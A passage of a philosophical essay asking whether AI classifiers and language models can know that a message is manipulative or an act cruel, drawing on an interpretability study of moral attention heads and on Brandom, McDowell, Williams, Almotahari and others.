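Liga and colleagues investigated whether the parts of a model that seem to produce moral verdicts respond to moral content, to any judgement of conduct by a norm, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involved prudence, etiquette, taste or the use of evidence. A further group described things that were better or worse without judging anyone's conduct.

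Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 of them. The raters agreed almost perfectly about which phrase in a pair was better, with an alpha of 0.977. That is far above the 0.61 for manipulation, but they were comparing short phrases that differ in one obvious respect, not whole conversations.

The researchers then studied *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on the phrase about mocking, but replaced one head's output with what the same head had produced for the phrase about comforting. If the model's answer moved towards "good", that head had affected the answer. They had used an earlier set of moral pairs to pick out the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality.

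Almost all heads had larger effects on the moral pairs than on neutral ones, so comparing effect sizes directly would have made nearly the whole model look specialized for morality. In one model, the average effect was 2.25 times as large on moral pairs. When the comparison pairs also ended in "is morally" and had the same possible answers, the ratio fell to 1.03. The researchers therefore compared the share of the total effect that came from the ten chosen heads. If the effects of all the heads on a pair add up to 2 and the ten chosen heads contribute 0.5, their share is 25%.

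On the new pairs, the ten heads had about the same share for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Removing the heads reduced the models' preference for the better phrase by about a fifth to a quarter for both kinds of pair. On the ETHICS scenarios, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, whereas removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

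These heads aren't specific to norms. Liga and colleagues added pairs in which something good or bad merely happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. The heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about conduct when the word "morally" was absent.

A different kind of component responded to the word "morally". *Features* are recurring patterns that a separate program extracts from a model's activity, and the researchers had found some that seemed to mark moral prompts. When a prompt ended in "is morally", these features were 70 to 99% as active for harmless descriptions, such as one about the harvest after steady rain, as for moral ones. They were nearly inactive for real moral pairs without that word.

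The models carry information about which standard is at stake, although the results so far suggest that they represent good and bad in general and don't represent morality separately. When a prompt ended in "is a matter of", every model gave the highest probability to the annotators' chosen standard in at least 81% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. A probe trained on the main pairs was also tested on pairs of nearly identical phrases, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. It picked out the one that was a moral matter 90% of the time. In the eight smaller models, where the researchers could test how this information influenced the verdicts, removing it usually weakened the moral verdicts by only a few per cent.

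The study is limited as evidence about thick terms because it measured the probabilities of words such as "good" and "wrong" after very short phrases, not whether a model applies "cruel" correctly or how it explains itself in conversation. When the models had to choose between two options, the ten heads had a larger effect than every random set of heads in only about half of the models. Nobody yet knows exactly what the heads compute.

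A probe for "manipulative" that is trained only on manipulative and friendly messages may learn to recognise anything bad. The training data should also include, as controls, messages that are rude, gloomy or simply bad news but not manipulative. The shared direction that Reblitz-Richardson found could have a similar source, though he studied different models and read their activity without testing most of its effects.

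### What the labels track

A classifier's score is evidence of how reliably it applies a particular label to a particular kind of text, as particular annotators apply it. A retailer can't assume that a score measured on Reddit holds for sales messages, just as the reader's success with her own community's messages didn't carry over to the other community's. And if the annotators share a mistake, a program scores higher by copying it.

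Within those limits, some classifiers track something, because their labels differ when researchers change how a conversation came about, and small models rank clear right and wrong actions much better than chance. The other tests rule out some explanations of what they track. If the lists of relevant features stay the same despite added noise, the model isn't simply responding to the length or emotional tone of a text. A component isn't responding to moral content if it is as active for a good harvest as for a theft.

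It is harder to tell whether a classifier is responding to manipulation or to the cues that usually accompany it, since either would let it classify most messages correctly. We would need cases where the cues don't track manipulation. The pharmacy's reminder has a cue but isn't manipulative, and an honest and a dishonest deadline can use identical words. A judge that had access to the shop's records, excused the pharmacy and objected to the seller of useless vitamins would be responding to something closer to what the reader responds to.

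Even then, its success wouldn't show that the property is normative. Väyrynen and McDowell could accept the same reference labels for all these messages, so a program that matched every label would be consistent with both their accounts.

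## Whether AI classifiers meet the conditions

Suppose a program labels the shopping assistant's message "manipulative" and is right about nearly all the retailer's other messages too. Reliability is only one of the conditions that philosophers have placed on knowing. The others concern what the program can do with the label, how it arrived at it, whether it has any idea of its own reliability, and whether it grasps why people mind manipulation. It helps to consider three kinds of program separately:

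- The *narrow classifier* has learned from a few thousand labelled messages. It receives a message and outputs one number, such as 0.83.
- The *one-word model* is a language model that receives a message and the question "Is this manipulative?", and has to answer at once with "yes" or "no".
- The *reasoning model* is a language model that also receives the shop's records and a written definition of manipulation, and writes out several steps before its verdict.

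### Being right, and knowing what follows

Any of the three could be reliable, but under different conditions. The narrow classifier is reliable only if new messages resemble those it was trained on. A language model's answers also vary with the wording of the question. Suppose the one-word model judges 95% of messages correctly when the staff ask "Is this manipulative?" and 80% when they ask "Would you call this manipulative?" A reliabilist then has to decide which questions, as well as which messages, to count when assessing the model's reliability.

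The reasoning model also depends on its definition. If the definition counts every mention of the customer's family as manipulation, a model that follows it perfectly will classify the pharmacy's insulin reminder as manipulative, however carefully it reasons. The model might do better by departing from the definition, but then the definition would no longer be the basis for its verdicts.

Like Brandom's "gleeb" device, the narrow classifier fails the inferential-role condition, because it outputs a score such as 0.83 without inferring anything from it. An engineer could connect the classifier to a filter that blocks high-scoring messages, but the engineer, not the classifier, would have concluded that such messages shouldn't go out.

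A language model can produce the right sort of sentences about what follows from a verdict. If we ask whether the customer has a complaint, or whether a genuine deadline would change the verdict, it will probably give sensible answers. The one-word model's short answers don't count against it here, since people also give one-word answers and we judge their understanding by what they could go on to say.

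But the same language model might also run the shopping assistant. It could label the ten-minute message manipulative in one chat and write a similar one in the next. The copywriter who picks manipulative messages because they sell is no more consistent, but a colleague can remind her what she said yesterday. A model normally starts each chat with no record of the others, so it is harder to say it has committed itself to anything.

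### Whether a language model infers anything

On Brandom's account, a report counts as an observation only if the observer didn't reach it by reasoning. The narrow classifier meets this condition trivially, as a thermometer does. It multiplies and adds, but none of its intermediate numbers is a judgement it could reason from.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that something similar is probably true of language models. They don't claim that models think. Their conclusion is that if models do, they probably move from thought to thought only by association:

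1. If the only ways to change a transition between two thoughts directly are repeated exposure and something like reward or punishment, and giving reasons has no effect, the transition is probably an association.
2. These are the only ways to change a language model's transitions directly.
3. So if language models think, they probably only associate.

Gottlieb and colleagues compare further training to changing an association that doesn't respond to reasons. A person who was once sick after eating a certain fish may feel ill at its smell even when she knows that the fish wasn't to blame. Similarly, a model that had only ever read "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would continue "sleep" with "furiously", but would stop after enough ordinary text, much as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes with food. When human raters give low scores to answers such as "that's a stupid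 question", the scores act like a punishment.

If the argument is sound, the one-word model meets the condition of not inferring. Oddly, the reasoning model would meet it too, because it would write "The deadline was false, so the message was manipulative" without having inferred anything.

Conversation is the difficult case. If we tell the model that the deadline was real and that the customer had asked for a reminder about her family, it may withdraw the label, which looks like a response to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a chat doesn't change the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, and they think any standing beliefs the model has are in its weights. They conclude that the model can't come to believe what we tell it during a chat, so it can't withdraw the label for that reason, because nobody acts for a reason she doesn't believe.

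But they also count passing judgements as thoughts, and a passing judgement could be the model's activity as it processes the text. That activity does change. They also admit that learning from a prompt doesn't look much like association. For instance, if a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can go on to pair 4 with 9. The second premise is therefore doubtful, and if the reasoning model thinks at all, it may well infer. Brandom could then allow that it knows the message was manipulative, but not that it observed this.

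We also can't assume that the written steps produced the verdict. The physicist who reports a meson cites the trail only when someone challenges her, and a model might likewise reach its answer first and then write steps to defend it. We can test this by changing a step, such as "the deadline was false" to "the deadline was real", and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Knowing how reliable it is

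If about 83% of the messages that score near 0.83 are manipulative, the narrow classifier is *calibrated*, and its users can treat 0.83 as the probability that such a message is manipulative. Producing what looks like an estimate of its own reliability doesn't mean the classifier knows how reliable it is, any more than a margin of error printed on the case means a thermometer knows how accurate it is. The engineers could also make the classifier withhold a label whenever the score is between 0.3 and 0.7. This resembles the judgement about risk that Sosa requires for reflective knowledge, except that the engineers, rather than the classifier, made the judgement.

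A language model comes closer to what Sellars wanted. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reviews evidence that models have some ability to estimate what they know and to predict their own behaviour. In one experiment, a researcher inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activity and checked whether the model's reports about itself reflected the concept. The model's ability to do this was limited and very unreliable. Fenoglio adds that a correlation between a system's states and its reports isn't the same as being answerable for the reports.

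An easier way to give a model information about its reliability is to put its test results in the prompt. The model could then cite them as a premise when someone challenged a verdict. It couldn't remember learning the word, but most adults can't either. So Sellars's condition doesn't seem to be a separate obstacle for a language model, because a model that can know anything can probably know how often it is right.

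### Grasping the point

The narrow classifier uses "manipulative" only to produce the number. A language model can also produce an explanation of why the pharmacy's reminder is fair and the same words from a seller of useless vitamins are not. McDowell's argument against disentangling only requires a competent judge to understand why people object to manipulation, so a model's indifference doesn't automatically disqualify it. His view of perception requires more, because the judge must respond to a reason *as* a reason. For Williams, a language model might at best resemble the anthropologist, who follows the villagers' use of "chaste" but doesn't live by the concept. But the anthropologist has concerns of her own that help her imagine the villagers' concerns.

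Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, makes the condition more definite with a comparison from Michael Dummett. Someone might sort the final positions of chess games by whether a player has won. She doesn't have the concept of winning unless she also knows that players normally aim to win and choose their moves accordingly. Similarly, people use "manipulative" to decide how they may influence one another and what they can complain about. The narrow classifier sorts cases, but it neither uses the term in these ways nor knows that people do. A language model can describe how people use the term, but philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to have the concept.

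### Whether models give and ask for reasons

Some philosophers think Brandom's account fits language models rather well. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, point out that a model that receives only text learns a word through its connections with other words. It learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, with no sign that only the first is supposed to be true by definition. Critics have objected that inferentialism doesn't separate the two kinds of connection either. Arai and Tsugawa treat this as a similarity between the theory and the models.

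They also think that models are subject to norms, because people correct them. In a common method, a rater compares two answers and picks the better one. A second program learns to give each answer a score that predicts such choices. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the probability that a rater prefers the first is about 73%. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. Arai and Tsugawa regard a bad rating as a sanction, like the disapproval that teaches a child how to use a word.

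They also propose that models and people establish what is true for such models by interacting. This is hard to accept for "manipulative". If all the raters worked in a trade whose members consider appeals to family duty fair, the model would learn to classify them that way, and on this proposal there would be no standard by which the raters were all wrong. Brandom's own account allows people to be mistaken about what they have committed themselves to. We can accept that raters are the source of a model's standards and still hold that they can be wrong.

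Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models are *sapient*, Brandom's word for creatures that use concepts in reasoning. *Sentient* creatures are conscious of their surroundings, as animals are. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, cites Simonelli's inferentialist paper on language models, *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), for the suggestion that a system could be sapient without being sentient. If so, a program that has never felt pain or horror might still master "cruel", much as Brandom could grant colour concepts to a woman born blind.

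Sambrotta thinks current models fail for a different reason. In his view, following a rule takes more than behaving in line with it. Adults who correct a child treat her as having made a claim that she must now defend or withdraw, whereas training a model only adjusts it to reproduce statistical patterns. The model's outputs are therefore simulations of assertion, with the form of claims but without anyone having undertaken the commitments that normally go with them.

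A defender can reply that raters judge which answer is better, not which is more common, and often choose an answer because it is correct. The defender can add that a neurologist watching a child learn to talk would also see only changing dispositions. Arai and Tsugawa make a similar point using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's idea that a practice can look like a set of norms to those inside it and like regularities to those outside. However, this helps the case for a language model only if the model is inside the practice.

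Fenoglio denies that a classifier undertakes a commitment when it applies a label such as "cruel", and he doesn't think better performance could change this. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must be in a position where others can challenge and sanction her, and where she bears the consequences if she loses her entitlement. Tests of ability can't detect this position because it is a position in a practice. On his view, only people answer for a mistaken label, even if the model produces an apology when a user shows that the label was wrong.

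But if standing depends on a practice, a change in the practice could confer it. Brandom thinks that adults make five-year-olds responsible for their words partly by treating them as responsible. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do the same for machines, so his argument supports only the claim that models don't bear commitments now. The argument also has the surprising result that one of two identical programs might know that a message is manipulative while the other doesn't, because only the first belongs to a society that holds it responsible for what it says.

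When a shop publishes a classifier's labels under its own name, it commits itself to them, and customers can complain to it if the labels are wrong. The article that Sambrotta discusses rejects the idea that chatbots make assertions on someone else's behalf, because there is usually no identifiable person or body behind the words. Here the shop is such a body, but its commitment to the labels doesn't make the program a knower.

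Part of the disagreement may come from treating several questions as one. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) argues that disputes about whether models take part in linguistic practice conflate different dimensions of meaning and agency. The paper builds on Huw Price's distinction between two kinds of representation. Roughly, the first is varying with something in the surroundings, as a fuel gauge does, and the second is having a role in reasoning. The narrow classifier may have the first without the second. A language model with no access to the shop's records may handle the reasoning well and still be unable to tell a false deadline from a true one.

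### Respect for the listener

Almotahari argues from morality that language models can't make assertions:

1. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect*, a disposition to give her listener's aim in the conversation its proper weight when she decides what to say, and to act accordingly.
2. Current language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To assert something, a speaker needs the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when an assertion goes well, and this requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
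5. So current language models can't assert anything.

Almotahari supports the second premise by comparing two cases. Someone who asks a lost stranger whether he needs help, then walks off as he starts to reply, treats him badly, but a user who closes a chat window while a model is answering doesn't owe it an apology. Almotahari thinks that when people work together, respect on one side creates a duty to return it. On this view, if the model respected its user, she would owe it respect too. She plainly doesn't, so the model doesn't respect her.

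Some users feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares this to the discomfort players feel when they have to hurt a dog in a video game, even though they know there is no dog.

Almotahari then draws on Dummett's view that understanding what it is for an English sentence to be true includes knowing how to use truth to guide what one asserts. Almotahari thinks this knowledge requires discursive respect, and that a model, lacking it, doesn't understand what it would be for "The message was manipulative" to be true. If so, it is hard to see how the model could know what the sentence means. Almotahari presents this as a challenge to defenders of language models, not as a proof.

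One reply is that we may owe the model nothing because nothing we do can hurt it. Almotahari suggests that people are owed this respect because disrespect can harm them, for instance by making them feel small. A program might dependably take account of what its user wants to know even though disrespect could not harm it. Almotahari answers that nothing could serve the function of respect without also creating a duty to return it. But a user who wants to know whether a message is manipulative can rely on the program's disposition whether or not that disposition creates such a duty.

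The step to meaning is also open to doubt. A person who is incapable of caring what her listeners want to know would still seem to understand what it is for a sentence to be true. Almotahari compares such a speaker to a head of department who has no respect for his colleagues and so doesn't know how to achieve the department's aims. He might still know what those aims are.

Almotahari says that even if the whole argument succeeds, models could still have beliefs and knowledge of the world. The argument is a much bigger problem for Brandom's account of knowledge, in which knowing depends on making claims, than for a reliabilist's.

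### The machine as outsider

McDowell's argument against disentangling relies on the premise that no outsider could learn which new acts people will call cruel without grasping why they object to such acts. The premise would be false if a program without that grasp labeled 1,000 new acts and its labels matched people's as often as people's labels match one another's. McDowell's argument would then fail, but this wouldn't show that a neutral description can pick out all and only the acts that count as cruel.

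If a program is given the case "He humiliated her for fun", the person who wrote it has already done most of the evaluating. A fair test would describe what happened without evaluative words like "humiliated" and would include irrelevant facts. It would also need cases that differ from the training examples as much as the pharmacy's reminder differs from an ordinary appeal to guilt, because a high score on more posts of the same kind wouldn't be enough.

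If the program classifies new cases correctly by itself, it doesn't matter that its labels came from people who share the outlook. A defender of McDowell might object that the program is just relying on their judgement. But the visitor who studied 500 of the reader's labels had the same help, and McDowell claimed that the visitor would still go wrong on new cases. The objection has some force if the program needs fresh labels every time sellers invent a new trick, because insiders can often judge a new trick without any.

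A second reply is that the program is no longer an outsider. Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, compare a language model with a child who learns what "fair" means by connecting it with effort, reward and the rules people follow. They take a concept to be a set of such connections. Because models acquire these connections from huge amounts of text, they think even a model that nobody has adjusted to human preferences already grasps morality "in concept". If they are right, a language model that predicts uses of "cruel" has the sort of understanding McDowell considers necessary, and its success is no evidence against him.

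This notion of a concept is not very demanding, though, since the connections could all be between words. If correct sorting always proved that the program had understood the point, no program could count against McDowell, so his defenders need some other sign of understanding.

We could test McDowell's premise by training one of two programs on ordinary moral talk, then training both on the same neutral descriptions and labels. The result would support the premise if the first program did much better on unusual cases, and count against it if the second did equally well. Liga and colleagues found that the same parts of a language model respond to many kinds of good and bad, which suggests that such models use some evaluative information. But a general signal for "bad" is much less than an understanding of why people object to cruelty.

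The third reply is that shapelessness never ruled out a successful program. A trained program computes a function from descriptions to labels, and McDowell could accept that such a function exists. He denied that cruel acts must form a kind that anyone could recognise in non-evaluative terms. The program's millions of parameters don't give us a common feature that we can understand.

This reply works, but it concedes that if a program learned from a few thousand neutral descriptions and then judged new ones correctly, cruel acts would have to share a pattern that a finite system can pick up, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued. A list of cruel acts would be no help with an act that wasn't on it. Only the more modest version of shapelessness would survive, on which people can't state the pattern or use it as a guide. That wouldn't support Hare's view either, because he thought a human outsider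 could notice the resemblance.

The best outsider would therefore be a narrow classifier trained only on neutral descriptions. Language models are more likely to succeed, but their success would be harder to interpret because their training data includes so much of what people think about cruelty. So existing programs haven't refuted McDowell's argument, although a good enough narrow classifier could.

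### Reading a classifier like a thermometer

Most philosophers think that knowing something requires believing it. A person's beliefs explain her behaviour by showing why it made sense from her point of view. Almotahari points out that saying a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold doesn't explain its behaviour in this way. We can explain what a thermostat does without giving it a point of view, and the same is true of the narrow classifier.

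It is harder to say whether language models have beliefs. Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs whenever attributing beliefs to it best explains its behaviour. On that view, language models may well have beliefs, and so may very simple animals. A reliabilist who accepts this view can say that a reliable language model knows the message was manipulative. If belief requires more, the reliabilist can say only that the model's output carries the information that the message was manipulative.

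People who use an AI classifier may gain knowledge from it even if it has none itself. Edward Craig distinguished being told something by a person from learning something by observing that person. Almotahari suggests that language models might be like reliable clocks in this respect, or perhaps like animals that give alarm calls.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that the outputs mean anything. When someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intentions determine whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment. They argue that words need such intentions to have meaning, and that language models lack the right kind. "Manipulative" is ambiguous too, since it can describe treatment with the hands. Yet they accept that people can acquire knowledge from these outputs. To learn from the label, the shop's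 manager needs to know only that it normally appears on messages that put unfair pressure on customers.

He also needs the concept of manipulation, because otherwise he would learn no more from the label than from "gleeb". If he has the concept, the label is correct, and the classifier is reliable about messages like this one, then he can know that the message was manipulative, even if the classifier knows nothing. On Väyrynen's view, he would need a further judgement to know that its being manipulative counts against sending it.

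The makers of a thermometer can check it against melting ice and boiling water, but the makers of a classifier have to check it against people's verdicts, including any mistakes the annotators share. Relying on a classifier is therefore partly like taking the annotators' word, and the manager may be left with a verdict he doesn't understand, like the tourist who gives up meat on a friend's advice. If the reasoning model points to the false deadline, the manager can look at the records and see for himself what was wrong. He then no longer has to rely on the model for that part of the verdict.

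The table shows what each answer implies about whether the program knows that the assistant's message was manipulative, assuming that the label is correct and that the program labels messages of this kind reliably.

| Answer | Narrow classifier | One-word model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellars and Brandom | No. It sorts, but makes no claims. | Only if it can undertake commitments. Sellars would also require it to know that it is reliable. | The same, but the knowledge would be inferred, not observed. |
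| Reliabilism | No, because it has no beliefs. | Yes, if it has beliefs. | Yes, if it has beliefs and its definition is a good guide to such messages. |
| McDowell | No. It responds blindly. | Only if it understands why people mind manipulation and can respond to reasons as reasons. | The same. A definition can't replace that understanding. |
| Williams | No. It doesn't use the concept. | Probably not in the way an insider does. At best it resembles the anthropologist. | The same. A definition doesn't make it an insider. |
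| What is tracked is not normative | No, though it may track the non-evaluative features. | Possibly, if it has beliefs, but it need not know that anything counts against the message. | The same, provided that the definition picks out the right features. |
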